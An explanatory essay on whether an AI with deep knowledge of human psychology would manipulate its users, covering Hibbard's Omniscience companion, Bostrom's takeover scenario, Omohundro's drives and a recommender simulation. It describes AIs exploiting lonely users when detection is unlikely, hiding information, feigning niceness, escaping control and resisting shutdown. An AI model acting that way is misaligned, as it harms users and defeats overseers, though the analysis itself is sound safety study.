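# Whether a superhuman AI with full knowledge of human psychology would manipulate its users

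## What is the scenario of an all-knowing AI that manipulates its users?

Whether a superhuman AI with full knowledge of human psychology would manipulate its users is a question in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how people might prevent it. Those who answer yes usually argue that people make predictable mistakes, that a system that knew those mistakes in detail could use them to steer what people do, and that a system with a goal will use whatever helps achieve it. Critics dispute every step: such a system might have no reason to manipulate anyone, perhaps nothing could ever know people that well, and people may be harder to influence than the argument assumes.

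*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) contains the fullest early version of the scenario. Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, first self-published the book online in 2014. Much of it is mathematics, but it opens with a story about a company called Omniscience and its AI.

### The Omniscience AI

Hibbard starts with Google's self-driving car as of 2014, which could not manipulate anyone because its model of the street could not represent a plan to do so. Engineers compiled its maps and specified how it should respond to a cyclist coming up on the right or a pedestrian waiting at the corner. The car measured distances more precisely than its passenger did, but the passenger understood everything in the car's model and much more, including the office building where the trip ended.

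Then he asks the reader to imagine that everyone has an electronic companion, housed in a phone-like device, clothes or jewellery. People talk to it, and it orders their food, places their calls, tells the car where to go, wakes them up, gives them the news, plays chess and chats. One corporation, Omniscience, supplies all the companions, which all connect to the same central AI.

This AI combines what it learns about each customer into a model of human society. The model maps friendships and business relations and shows in detail who influences whom. The AI can use it to predict how an idea or a product will spread by word of mouth and to determine how best to promote it. The model also covers politics, so the AI can work out how to promote public policies that favour Omniscience.

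No human can understand the model. Hibbard compares the task to taking the square root of a billion-digit number in one's head, since a brain has too few neurons for either. Because the AI learned the model itself, engineers also cannot build in a specific safeguard like the one that makes the car wait for the bicycle.

Hibbard asks the reader to imagine being Omniscience's chief executive. An ordinary tool has a limited job and its owner supplies the larger plan, as a passenger tells the car where to go. But the server can't explain what it has found out about billions of people and then ask for a decision, because nobody could understand the explanation. So the chief executive gives up and tells it, "Do what's best for the corporation. Maximize profits."

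A person with that instruction would weigh it against unstated rules, such as not stealing, but the AI has only the instruction. It will avoid a harmful act if the legal consequences would cut profits, unless it can find a way around those consequences. Hibbard writes that the AI may encourage people to become addicted to it and extend its senses into every aspect of their lives. It may also create social pressure on people without a companion to get one, or start a public movement against regulating AI. In a later chapter, he adds that the AI could fail to mention options it is steering people away from, or use destructive gossip to punish those who choose them. It might also try to make its users fall in love with it, which would give it influence over millions of people at once.

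According to Hibbard, these harms are worse than those of earlier technologies because people may never trace them to their cause. Drugs cause addiction, cars injure people, and fossil fuels change the climate, but people had time to notice each harm, find its cause and act. The Omniscience AI may work too subtly for anyone to identify it as the source, and it may deflect the blame onto others. Users who have become friends with their companions may also not want to blame them.

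Hibbard writes that the AI's behaviour "does not require malicious intent" on the part of the chief executive, who only wanted the company to do well. He calls the behaviour itself "malicious behavior", which is a little misleading because the AI bears no one ill will either. It is following an instruction and has a very good idea of what will satisfy it.

Hibbard then has the chief executive try the instruction "Maximize profits but don't harm anyone." The AI may ask whether it counts as harm to drive a hard bargain, sell people things they don't really need, or lobby the government. If the AI is generous with everyone, the company will go out of business and harm its stockholders, who will lose their money. To settle such trade-offs, the chief executive would have to understand the AI's model of society, which was the original problem.

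### Some terms

Hibbard proposes replacing verbal instructions with numbers that reflect people's well-being as well as profit. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the system tries to make as large as it can. For the Omniscience AI, that number is profit. A route planner whose utility function scores journeys only by speed will send lorries down a village street at night to save a minute, because the villagers' sleep does not affect the score.

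The system also needs an *environment model*, a learned picture of the world and the people in it, to predict what its actions will lead to. A video service has a small environment model of a viewer if it predicts that someone who has just finished one crime series will start another. The Omniscience AI models nearly everybody and how they affect each other.

*Irrationality* here means the ways a person's choices depart from what would best serve their preferences, or what they value. For example, someone who wants above all to be rested tomorrow but starts another episode at one in the morning is irrational in this sense. Hibbard's examples are that people give more generously just after reading about others in terrible circumstances, and that strong emotions can make it hard to act sensibly, as when a love affair ends badly and leads to legal trouble. He expects such flaws to be obvious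 to a system like the Omniscience AI, but a separate argument is needed to explain why it would exploit them.

*Persuasion* is changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. *Manipulation* is influence that works around or against the person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. For example, a gym employee can persuade a customer to buy a membership by working out the cost per visit and letting the customer check the sum. If the employee instead waits for the first week of January, when the customer feels guilty about Christmas, and sets a timer beside the contract, that is manipulation, even if the membership is a good buy.

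### What the story assumes

Some of the scenario's assumptions are large. The AI is more intelligent than people and knows a great deal about individuals and society. Everybody has a companion, so the AI can observe and talk to everybody. Its only goal is profit.

The scenario also has one company running everything, but in his chapter on politics Hibbard calls it likely that several superintelligent systems will exist, each serving its own owners or clients. Competition would change the scenario, since a rival's companion could tell a user what Omniscience's companion had left out. But Hibbard thinks the outcome of such competition is very hard to predict, and possibly very bad for at least some people.

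The scenario does not require the AI to be malicious or conscious. Hibbard mentions a debate over whether AI systems can have intentions at all, but he holds the people who designed the system's utility function responsible either way. If such a system has an intention, it is to maximise the function they designed, and if it has none, the intention behind its actions is theirs.

He also warns against expecting the AI to resemble a scheming human. It would spy, lie and manipulate "only if those actions increase utility values", and it would not share most human quirks. For example, he writes that it would gain nothing by avoiding Friday the thirteenth, though it might gain something by letting people think it was superstitious.

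Hibbard's AI has less than "full knowledge" and, despite the company's name, is not omniscient. He describes detailed maps of relationships and a good deal of information about them, but in the opening story most of this concerns who influences whom, and little concerns what any one person thinks or feels. He treats the system's predictions as probabilities because the system observes only part of the world. He later says that any real system's model of its environment will be an approximation, limited by what the system can observe and how much it can compute.

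Full knowledge is an idealisation, like the frictionless plane in physics. It lets one ask whether a system would manipulate people before settling how well any system could know them. But a conclusion about complete knowledge may not hold for partial knowledge. A system that sometimes misjudges people will sometimes get caught, and that risk changes which actions serve its goals.

### Bostrom's version

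In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a well-known book on the dangers of highly capable AI. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group that November, lists six "superpowers" that Bostrom says would matter to an AI that wanted to take control of the world: social manipulation, amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, get support and encourage the courses of action it wanted.

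Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI that could outsell any living salesperson would not yet qualify.

The AI in Bostrom's takeover scenario starts out with the researchers who made it, pretends to be nice while it prepares, and escapes if it has to. It doesn't need social skills at first, since an AI that was good enough at AI research could build them for itself. Hibbard's AI has no need to escape, because its customers carry it around and tell it their plans, and influencing them is part of its ordinary business. Hibbard's scenario is less demanding because it requires no plan to seize the world, and it could go badly wrong even if the AI's social skill fell well short of Bostrom's standard.

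The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book, questioned the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had said that a supercomputer would be to a human as a human is to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse. The objection applies less to Hibbard's scenario, because the Omniscience AI gets much of its reach from being in everyone's pocket, and a less intelligent system in the same place would have some of that reach too. But Hibbard also assumes that a much better model of people would let the AI steer them much better, and Davis's doubt applies fully to that assumption.

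### The charge of speculation

Many AI researchers thought this kind of work was premature. *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* is a friendly interview from March 2015 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI and is one of Hibbard's listed affiliations. Even so, the interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, opened with a criticism by the computer scientist Michael Littman. Littman had written that proposing specific remedies for such a vague threat was like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars."

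Hibbard accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. The first car designers probably knew that cars would carry people at speed and would need a concentrated store of energy. They also knew from horse carriage accidents that speed can injure people, and that concentrated fuel can burn or explode, so they could see the main dangers before anyone had settled on a design. He said it is just as plain that future AI will have to know a lot about people as individuals to serve them well, and that people will not be able to monitor its every action. He added that no single car carries all of humanity, and that people have time to notice a slow harm such as pollution. But an AI with a detailed model of society and an instruction to maximise profits may be hard to correct once it is running.

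His second reply is weaker. He pointed out that any agent that can always rank its options consistently behaves as if it had a utility function, so an analysis of such agents will apply whatever future systems look like inside. That is right, but it applies equally to an AI that puts its users first and one that maximises profit, so it cannot show which of the two people will get. The reply about cars is stronger because it rests on two concrete properties that anyone can check for in a given product.

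Elsewhere in the interview, Hibbard worried that people will want close, personal relationships with AI systems, and that those relationships will enable the intrusion and manipulation. The story only touches on this. At a conference in San Juan that January, he had found plenty of concern about technical risks and unemployment, but not much about AI companions or the power of the servers' owners to manipulate society. Those owners may well intend harm, though the Omniscience story shows that harm can happen without anyone intending it.

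### Companions in 2026

In the book, Hibbard forecast that companions much like those from Omniscience would "probably be available within 15 years", or by about 2030, and that only a small percentage of people would decline to use them. He was modest about predicting dates. He had lost a bet, made in 1983, that a computer would beat the world Go champion by 2013.

Conversational companions arrived earlier than Hibbard predicted. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. That figure probably understates how accurate Hibbard's prediction was, because the companion he described is mostly an assistant that also makes conversation. In the same survey, 82% had used AI to look up information and 68% had asked it for advice, and Hibbard's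 companion provides both.

AI is not yet used by nearly everyone, and it is not the constant companion Hibbard imagined. Only 20% of the young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used it at least once a day, compared with around 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil. Nearly half of those in the three English-speaking countries had used it at most a few times in the past month. According to Pew Research Center figures cited in O'Sullivan's *AI as a secret confidant* (2026), 49% of American adults use chatbots, 10% turn to them for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for company.

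Survey findings on close relationships with AI are mixed. In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, people with AI friends most often gave the relationship a medium rating, though almost half of those in Australia rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland. People who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether this was a cause or an effect of having an AI companion. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), more than a third had an AI companion, and most of these found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This last finding comes closest to what Hibbard feared, since people who confide in an AI companion give it the knowledge that the scenario assumes.

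## How does the argument get from knowing human weaknesses to exploiting them?

A system could know all its users' weaknesses and never take advantage of them. A good doctor knows which patients will panic at the word "tumour", and uses that knowledge to pick a gentler word. Hibbard gets from knowing to exploiting in one sentence: the flaws in human rationality will be obvious to a system like the Omniscience AI, "which will act to exploit them". The reasons for this come from two chapters of his book, one on how an AI chooses its actions and one on harmful actions that nobody intended. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

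1. The system always picks the action with the highest expected utility.
2. People's responses affect that utility.
3. People are biased and emotional in predictable ways.
4. The system's environment model contains those patterns.
5. So the system will exploit those patterns whenever that pays better than anything else it could do.

Hibbard's own sentence does not include the word "whenever." The conclusion that the system will actually exploit people requires a further premise, that exploitation is sometimes its best option. Whether that is true depends on details such as how often the system would get caught.

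### How the system chooses an action

The expected utility of an action is the average utility it would bring if the system took it many times in the same situation. Hibbard illustrates this with a police robot that sees a hitman aiming a gun at someone. The hitman and the victim may each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine possible outcomes. Hibbard gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, with most of the value depending on the victim's safety. If the robot does nothing, the victim will probably die, and multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results gives an expected utility of 0.36. If it shoots, the hitman will probably die and the victim will probably be unhurt, and the expected utility is 0.764, so the robot shoots.

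A companion talks to its users for years, so it also has to consider how each action will affect what it can do later. Hibbard divides time into steps, and at each step the system acts and then observes something. Three equations define its choice:

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_{a \in A} v(ha)$$

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

$$\pi(h) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a \in A} v(ha)$$

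The symbols mean the following:

- $h$ is the history so far, meaning every action the system has taken and every observation it has received, in order.
- $a$ is one of the set $A$ of possible actions, such as offering a customer a subscription tonight. $ha$ is the history with that action added.
- $o$ is one of the set $O$ of possible observations, such as the customer saying yes. $hao$ is the history with both the action and the observation added.
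- $u(h)$ is the utility of the history at the present step, a number between 0 and 1.
- $\rho(o \mid ha)$ comes from the environment model. It is the probability that the system will observe $o$ if it takes action $a$ after history $h$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, utility two steps away counts for 0.81 of what it would count for now.
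- $v$ is value, which is present utility plus all the discounted utility the system can expect later.
- $\sum$ means adding up over all the possible observations, "max" is the highest value any action offers, and "argmax" is the action that offers it.
- $\pi$ is the system's policy, which gives the action it takes after each history.

In Hibbard's equations, the value of a history is its present utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probability. The system takes the action with the highest value. To find it, the system must look ahead through every possible sequence of actions and responses, which Hibbard compares to a giant game of chess. The equations assume enough computing power to finish this within a single step, so a real system would have to approximate.

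The equations don't distinguish people from the rest of the environment, so a customer's answer is an observation, like a change in the weather. If a customer is more likely to say yes just after an argument with her sister, a good environment model will give "yes" a higher probability at that moment, which raises the value of making the offer then. The system doesn't need a separate motive for taking advantage of her, or even the concept of a weakness, because it only has to predict what she will do.

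A designer could change this by giving low utility to histories in which the system exploits people, and Hibbard accepts that everything depends on the utility function. But the Omniscience AI's utility is profit, and a sale brings in the same money whether or not the customer thought it over.

### When exploitation pays

Suppose an AI companion can offer a customer a subscription that earns the company 10. If it makes a plain offer at an ordinary time of day, she will buy with probability 0.30, so the offer is worth 3. If it waits until she is lonely, she will buy with probability 0.50, so the offer is worth 5. But if somebody notices what the companion is doing, the company will lose 50. If the probability of detection is $p$, the timed offer is worth $5 - 50p$.

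The timed offer therefore beats the plain one only if $p$ is below 0.04. At 0.03 it is worth 3.5, and the system waits for the lonely moment. At 0.05 it is worth 2.5, and the system makes the plain offer. The system is the same in both cases, and only the odds are different. (Hibbard's utilities run from 0 to 1. Adding 50 to each possible result and dividing by 60 puts these figures on that scale without changing which offer wins.)

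Now suppose the companion gets better at recognising loneliness, so that the timed offer sells with probability 0.70. The offer is then worth $7 - 50p$, so making it is worthwhile at any $p$ below 0.08.

The companion may also learn which customers are likely to notice. Suppose $p$ averages 0.06 across all customers. At the original 0.50, timing the offer would be worth only 2 per customer, so a system that couldn't tell customers apart would make plain offers to all of them. But some customers may never discuss their offers with anyone, and for them $p$ might be 0.01. The timed offer is worth 4.5 with these customers, so a system that can identify them will exploit them and be straightforward with the rest. Lonely people may well be over-represented in that group.

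Knowing people better also makes honest offers more successful. A companion that knows who would enjoy the subscription might sell it with probability 0.60 at any time of day, which makes the plain offer worth 6. Even a timed offer that sells with probability 0.70 is then worth more only if $p$ is below 0.02. So a system that knows people better won't necessarily exploit them more. That depends on how much more it could earn by exploiting them than by using the same knowledge honestly.

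The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. If the company stood to lose 500 rather than 50, the original timed offer would pay only if $p$ were below 0.004. The company may lose money even without a regulator, because a customer who feels used can leave. Suppose she gets one plain offer a week, worth 3, and the weekly discount factor is 0.95. Her future offers are worth 57 today, so the system would risk losing them for an extra 2 only if $p$, here the chance of losing her, were below about 0.035. If the discount factor were 0.5, her future offers would be worth only 3, and the system would accept almost a two-in-three chance of losing her. A short-sighted system is therefore much more willing to exploit people than a patient one with the same knowledge.

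A central AI that manipulates many customers also runs the risk that one discovery will expose everything. Suppose manipulation would gain it an extra 2 from each of 1,000 customers, or 2,000 in total, and each customer independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is about 63%. If the scandal would cost 5,000, the expected loss is about 3,160, so the system does better by making plain offers to everyone. Hibbard expects the Omniscience AI to be too subtle for anyone to trace the harm to it, which in this example means that every customer's chance of noticing is close to zero. This is a much stronger assumption than that the AI can fool most people most of the time.

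Human sellers face similar trade-offs. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists Akerlof and Shiller argue that sellers will systematically exploit people's psychological weaknesses and ignorance as long as there is profit in it. In a 2015 interview with the IMF, Akerlof called the result a "phishing equilibrium", in which some investors will check whether they can make unusual profits from our weaknesses and, if they can, will invest there.

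This argument needs only a few sellers who look for opportunities to exploit customers. Not every seller has to maximise profit, and none has to do it perfectly, so the argument is stronger than Hibbard's for a market with many sellers. It also weakens the hope that competing companions would stop each other from exploiting customers. A rival could warn Omniscience's customers that they were being exploited, but it could also start exploiting them itself.

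### Secrets, confusion and affection

An *instrumental action* is something a system does because it helps achieve the goal, though it is not itself the goal and nobody asked for it. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being turned off because it can't win games while it is off. Hibbard prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions", because in his equations the system has no drives besides its utility function.

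Omohundro's drives mostly concern the system itself and its resources. Hibbard adds social behaviour. He lists sixteen things people do because it helps them survive and reproduce, and he expects advanced AI to share many of them.

Several involve information. People try to learn each other's secrets, keep their own, and find out when someone has discovered them. They mislead others and try not to get caught. An AI has a reason to do the same, because every observation improves its predictions, including observations of things people would rather keep private. Where its goal conflicts with what people want, it also gains by keeping them uninformed. Hibbard compares this to the way governments use secrecy and misinformation. In the subscription example, the companion lowers $p$ by keeping secrets.

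People also use complexity to confuse each other. Hibbard writes that an organisation with expertise in financial data may make financial structures more complicated to get an advantage over less sophisticated people, and that complex legislation can hide unpopular provisions. An AI whose model of the world is more complex than any human's could do this to everyone. For example, a companion could sell a phone contract with so many discounts and conditions that customers would have to ask the companion which version was cheapest.

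People also try to control others without seeming to, and try to avoid being controlled. They want others to love, like, respect or fear them, and Hibbard expects an AI to seek all of these for the influence they bring. He notes that politicians and advertisers already manipulate people's emotions, often with covert messages, and that social networks were experimenting with this when he wrote the book.

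The last few items are cooperating with others, understanding the environment and inventing tools, all of which could do people a great deal of good. The reasoning that implies an AI would lie also implies it would do science, and Hibbard thinks its discoveries and inventions could greatly benefit humanity.

We can't tell from the list which of these things a given system would do. A companion can hardly make a customer love it and fear it with the same message. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds a related limit in a more formal setting. He concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. In the Omniscience story we do know the goal, and a company that sells subscriptions probably has more use for its customers'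 affection than for their fear.

### The Othello program

In 1980, Hibbard wrote a program that played the board game Othello and won by limiting people's choices. It scored each position by adding up several features, and learned how much weight to give each one. A useless feature would end up with a weight of zero.

The program improved greatly when he added a feature for the number of moves open to it minus the number open to its opponent. It learned to keep its own options open and close off its opponent's. People who played against it often had only one or two legal moves, and nobody in his university department could beat it any more.

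Hibbard connects this with a 2013 theory by Wissner-Gross and Freer, in which intelligent behaviour comes from keeping as many futures open as possible. In one of their examples, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole balanced on top of it, because the cart can do less once the pole has fallen. Hibbard concludes that a utility-maximising system will try to increase its own options and reduce those of its competitors. A companion could do this by not telling its user about a rival product.

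The Othello program is a good example of manipulation without malice, but it supports only part of the argument. Hibbard thought of the feature himself, and the program, which had no information about its opponents' psychology, learned only how much the feature was worth. Leaving an opponent with only bad moves works just as well against a perfectly rational player, so the program wasn't exploiting irrationality. In Othello, one player's gain is also the other's loss, whereas a seller and a customer can both gain from a sale.

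### Which premises are open to doubt

By definition, the agent in Hibbard's equations picks the action with the highest expected utility. That premise is contestable as a prediction of how a real AI would behave.

Hibbard's case for using a utility function assumes that a system's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the system can compare any two outcomes, and transitive if a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A utility function can express any preferences that meet these conditions, and a system whose preferences don't meet them may be unable to decide what to do.

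Omohundro adds that inconsistent agents lose out. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles, and "adversaries have an incentive to find your irrationalities" and take your money. Omohundro offers this as a reason for an AI to remove its own irrationalities. Hibbard's argument applies the same reasoning to humans, who have irrationalities but can't simply rewrite themselves to remove them.

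Critics think this case for utility maximisation is weaker than it looks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses if it follows a suitable rule for making choices. Behaving like a perfect maximiser can also take more computation than the benefits justify. And almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, can be described as maximising some utility function, so the assumption predicts very little by itself. Tarsney uses the assumption in his own proofs but calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption".

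Experiments on current language models give mixed support to the assumption that a capable AI would have coherent goals. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, so transitivity seems to fit better as models improve. Many of the preferences had no obvious source in training, such as a tendency to avoid real estate tasks. But choosing consistently between two tasks is very different from planning years of conversations around a single goal.

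In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect how hard it works. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies, and worked out a ranking for each model that predicted about 94% of its further choices. They then presented writing tasks as competitions and told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. AI judges, who didn't know which outcome was at stake, preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

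When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time, so the models could have done better work. The sponsor also affected their writing, which was worse when a win would fund something harmful. So a system can have consistent preferences without acting to satisfy them. This counts against assuming that any capable AI will be a maximiser, but it doesn't rule out building one on purpose, as the company does in Hibbard's story.

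The other premises are empirical. For a company that sells things, people's responses almost certainly affect utility. Few would deny that people have predictable biases, but the argument requires the system to predict what a particular customer will do on a particular evening, not just general tendencies such as people giving more after reading a sad story. The thought experiment assumes the system has a model that can do this. Whether any real system could learn one is a separate question.

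The argument still has to get from "exploiting human weaknesses would help the system" to "the system will exploit them". Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that people who worry about AI often take this step too quickly. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

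Hibbard's equations have no such gap, because the system's utility already includes all of its goals. If fairness were one of them, exploiting a lonely customer would have a lower value from the start. So Thorstad's objection doesn't affect the argument's logic, but it counts against the assumption that profit is the system's only goal.

The objection also has less force here than against the claim Thorstad disputes, which is that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that an agent would need an extreme lack of concern for people to do that. Timing a subscription offer to exploit a user's weakness requires much less indifference. Many people who would never commit a serious crime have written advertisements that play on people's insecurities.

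### When cooperation pays better

Hibbard briefly notes that a system may sometimes find that cooperating with others maximises its utility, which follows from the same equations. In the subscription example, the system makes plain offers when the customer's future business is worth more than the extra profit from exploiting her. It is honest only because honesty is more profitable, so if the chance of detection fell from 0.05 to 0.03, it would go back to waiting until she was lonely to make its offers.

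Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider a more durable kind of cooperation, in which an advanced AI modifies its own utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining and making promises. They suggest that it might have reason to do this, contrary to the usual view, shared by Hibbard and Omohundro, that such a system will normally protect its utility function from change. An AI that really valued keeping its word would have a reason to be honest even when it could get away with lying.

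But the same kind of change to its utility function could also make the AI better at threats and blackmail, and such a change works only if others can see at least part of that function. Another AI system might be able to inspect it, but Omniscience's customers can't, so the AI could gain at least as much with them by saying it had changed its utility function as by actually changing it.

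## What does a working model of a system that knows its user completely show?

Hibbard's equations show when a system would exploit its users, but not how much worse off the users would be. Calculating that requires putting numbers on people's values and weaknesses. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) does this for a simulated video recommender. The recommender is far more limited than the Omniscience AI, but one version has all the information about its user that affects what she will watch.

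### The recommender

Every day the recommender picks one video out of 1,000 new ones. Its only goal is its score, which is 1 if the user watches the video to the end and 0 if she doesn't.

Ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each video. Five are for things people value, such as genre, storyline and characters. The other five are for tricks that keep people watching regardless, such as cliff-hangers and numbered lists. The user has ten matching numbers, five for her preferences and five for her irrationalities, meaning how susceptible she is to each trick.

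$\Delta_R$ is the distance between the user's preferences and what the video offers. To get $\Delta_R^2$, take the difference on each of the five preference features, square it, and add up the results. $\Delta_p$ is the same distance for the five irrationality features. The chance that she watches the whole video is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

A video that matched her on all ten features would have a 100% chance. The formula counts both kinds of match equally, so a cliff-hanger that suits her weakness raises that chance as much as a storyline that suits her taste.

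Her reward for watching a video depends only on her preferences. It equals $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$, where zero is the value of whatever else she would have done with the time, so she gains from a video only if $\Delta_R^2$ is below 0.10.

### Two videos

Suppose the user loves careful programmes about engineering but can't resist a numbered list. Video A is a calm documentary about repairing a suspension bridge. It misses her tastes by 0.1 on each of the five preference features, so $\Delta_R^2$ is 5 × 0.01, or 0.05. Its style does little to exploit her weaknesses, so $\Delta_p^2$ is 0.60. Video B counts down nine dangerous bridges and keeps the worst for last. It misses her tastes by 0.2 on each feature, so $\Delta_R^2$ is 0.20, but its tricks match her weaknesses almost perfectly, so $\Delta_p^2$ is only 0.05.

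She will finish video A with probability $e^{-0.65}$, or 52%, and gain 5 if she does. She will finish video B with probability $e^{-0.25}$, or 78%, and lose 10. The all-knowing recommender picks B. It knows exactly how much more she would value A, but its calculation leaves out her loss of 10.

The recommender still gives her what she values to the extent that this keeps her watching. A video with perfect tricks that missed her tastes by 0.4 on every feature would have only a 45% chance of a full view, so the recommender would pick the bridge documentary instead.

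### The simulation

Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 users and averaged the results. Four of their systems try to get full views and differ only in the information they have on the first day. The fifth is an *aligned system*, whose goal is to serve the preferences of the people it affects. It always recommends the video that best fits the user's preferences.

| System | Goal | Full views | User's average reward |
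|---|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and irrationalities | Full views | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Knows only preferences | Full views | Starts lower, then rises | Starts above −2.4, then falls |
| Knows only irrationalities | Full views | Starts lower, then rises | Starts below −2.4, then rises |
| Knows nothing | Full views | Starts below 40%, then rises | Starts between the two above |
| Aligned | Best fit to preferences | About 46% | About +3 |

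The systems with incomplete knowledge learn from what the user watches. Each one randomly generates 1,000 imaginary users and gives more weight to those who would have watched the same videos as the real user. It then recommends the video that these weighted users would be most likely to finish. It never gives up an immediate view to learn something useful for later, so its discount, in Hibbard's terms, is 0.

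The aligned system gets far fewer full views because people often don't finish the videos they would value most. A company that judged the two all-knowing systems by their viewing figures would choose the one that harms its users.

### Weaknesses or preferences

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI with any level of power is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their values. In the simulation, the formula for a full view is symmetrical, so the two kinds of knowledge are equally useful to the recommender, but they are not equally useful to the user.

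A recommender that knows only her weaknesses can choose the right tricks but has to guess her tastes, and its safest guess is the middle of each scale. If users' tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that guess misses by an average squared distance of 1/12 per feature, or about 0.42 over all five. At that distance, a full view leaves her worse off by about 32. A recommender that knows only her preferences has to guess which tricks will work, but a badly chosen trick does her no harm. It can win her attention only by offering something she values, and in this sense Gorman and Armstrong write that it "can (and must) offer a decent trade".

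The difference fades because all four systems optimize for full views and keep learning from the same user. The system that started with her preferences learns which tricks work on her and begins to sacrifice quality to use them. The one that started with her weaknesses learns her tastes and serves them a little better. Both end up recommending what the all-knowing system would have recommended from the start, and her reward approaches −2.4 in both cases.

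In this model, a user is therefore better off with a recommender that knows everything about her than with one that knows only how to hook her.

### Learning values directly

The simulation supports Gorman and Armstrong's advice that an AI should learn people's values directly. If it instead learned their biases first and then worked out what they would have chosen without them, it would acquire the dangerous knowledge before the useful knowledge. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, specifies that the preferences should come "labelled as preferences". The labels matter because the same behaviour can result from different combinations of preferences and mistakes.

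They have two situations in mind. In one, an AI may become good at predicting people before engineers have finished correcting its goal. It might then use that ability to stop them from changing the goal. In the other, a system like the recommender has the wrong goal but limited power, and each thing it learns about people's reactions gives it more power.

This advice has limits. In their own results, the recommender that started out knowing only preferences still learned the user's weaknesses by observing what the user watched. Teaching a system values first delays this, which helps only if somebody uses the time to give the system a better goal.

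A system may also learn a lot about its user in a short time. In another version of the simulation, the recommender learns one of the user's ten numbers, chosen at random, whenever she rejects a video. This represents a system that understands what its data mean, as a person might guess what put someone off from the moment she stopped watching. At first it performs no better than the system that knows nothing, but it soon overtakes both systems with partial knowledge and approaches the performance of the one that knows everything. Gorman and Armstrong worry that a company could store years of data that its system can't interpret, and that an improved system could then interpret it all at once.

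### What the −2.4 depends on

A rough calculation shows where the user's loss comes from. A 77% chance of a full view corresponds to a total squared distance of about 0.26. Preferences and irrationalities enter the formula in the same way, so about half of that, or 0.13, will be $\Delta_R^2$. The user then loses about 3 from a full view, and 77% of that is close to the loss of 2.4 in the simulation.

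The typical recommendation falls just short of the break-even point of 0.10, which follows from Gorman and Armstrong's choice to value watching a perfect video at 10. If that value were 15, the same recommendations would leave the user about 1.5 better off than if she had done something else, while the aligned system would leave her about 5 better off. But if the value were more than about 27, she would do better with the system that optimizes for views, because she would watch many more of its videos.

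The result also depends on the number of videos. The recommender has to compromise only because none of the day's 1,000 videos fits the user on all ten features. With a few thousand videos, it would usually find one close enough to her tastes for her to break even. With an unlimited supply, it would find a perfect match, and she would gain 10 every day even though the system optimized only for views. This counts against the scenario, since an AI companion that writes its own messages has a nearly unlimited supply.

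The result holds because the model puts tastes and weaknesses on separate features, so they never conflict directly, though in life they often do. For example, a better episode wouldn't help a tired viewer who can't resist watching another. The model can't represent her problem because it gives not watching a value of zero every night.

The model assumes that the tricks themselves have no value to the user, good or bad. Gorman and Armstrong point out that this may understate the harm, since people may dislike being exploited, or even suspecting it. They also cite an experiment in which some clicks came from people who couldn't find what they were looking for, so a system that maximised clicks would have made their search harder. But the assumption can also overstate the harm, because many people enjoy cliff-hangers.

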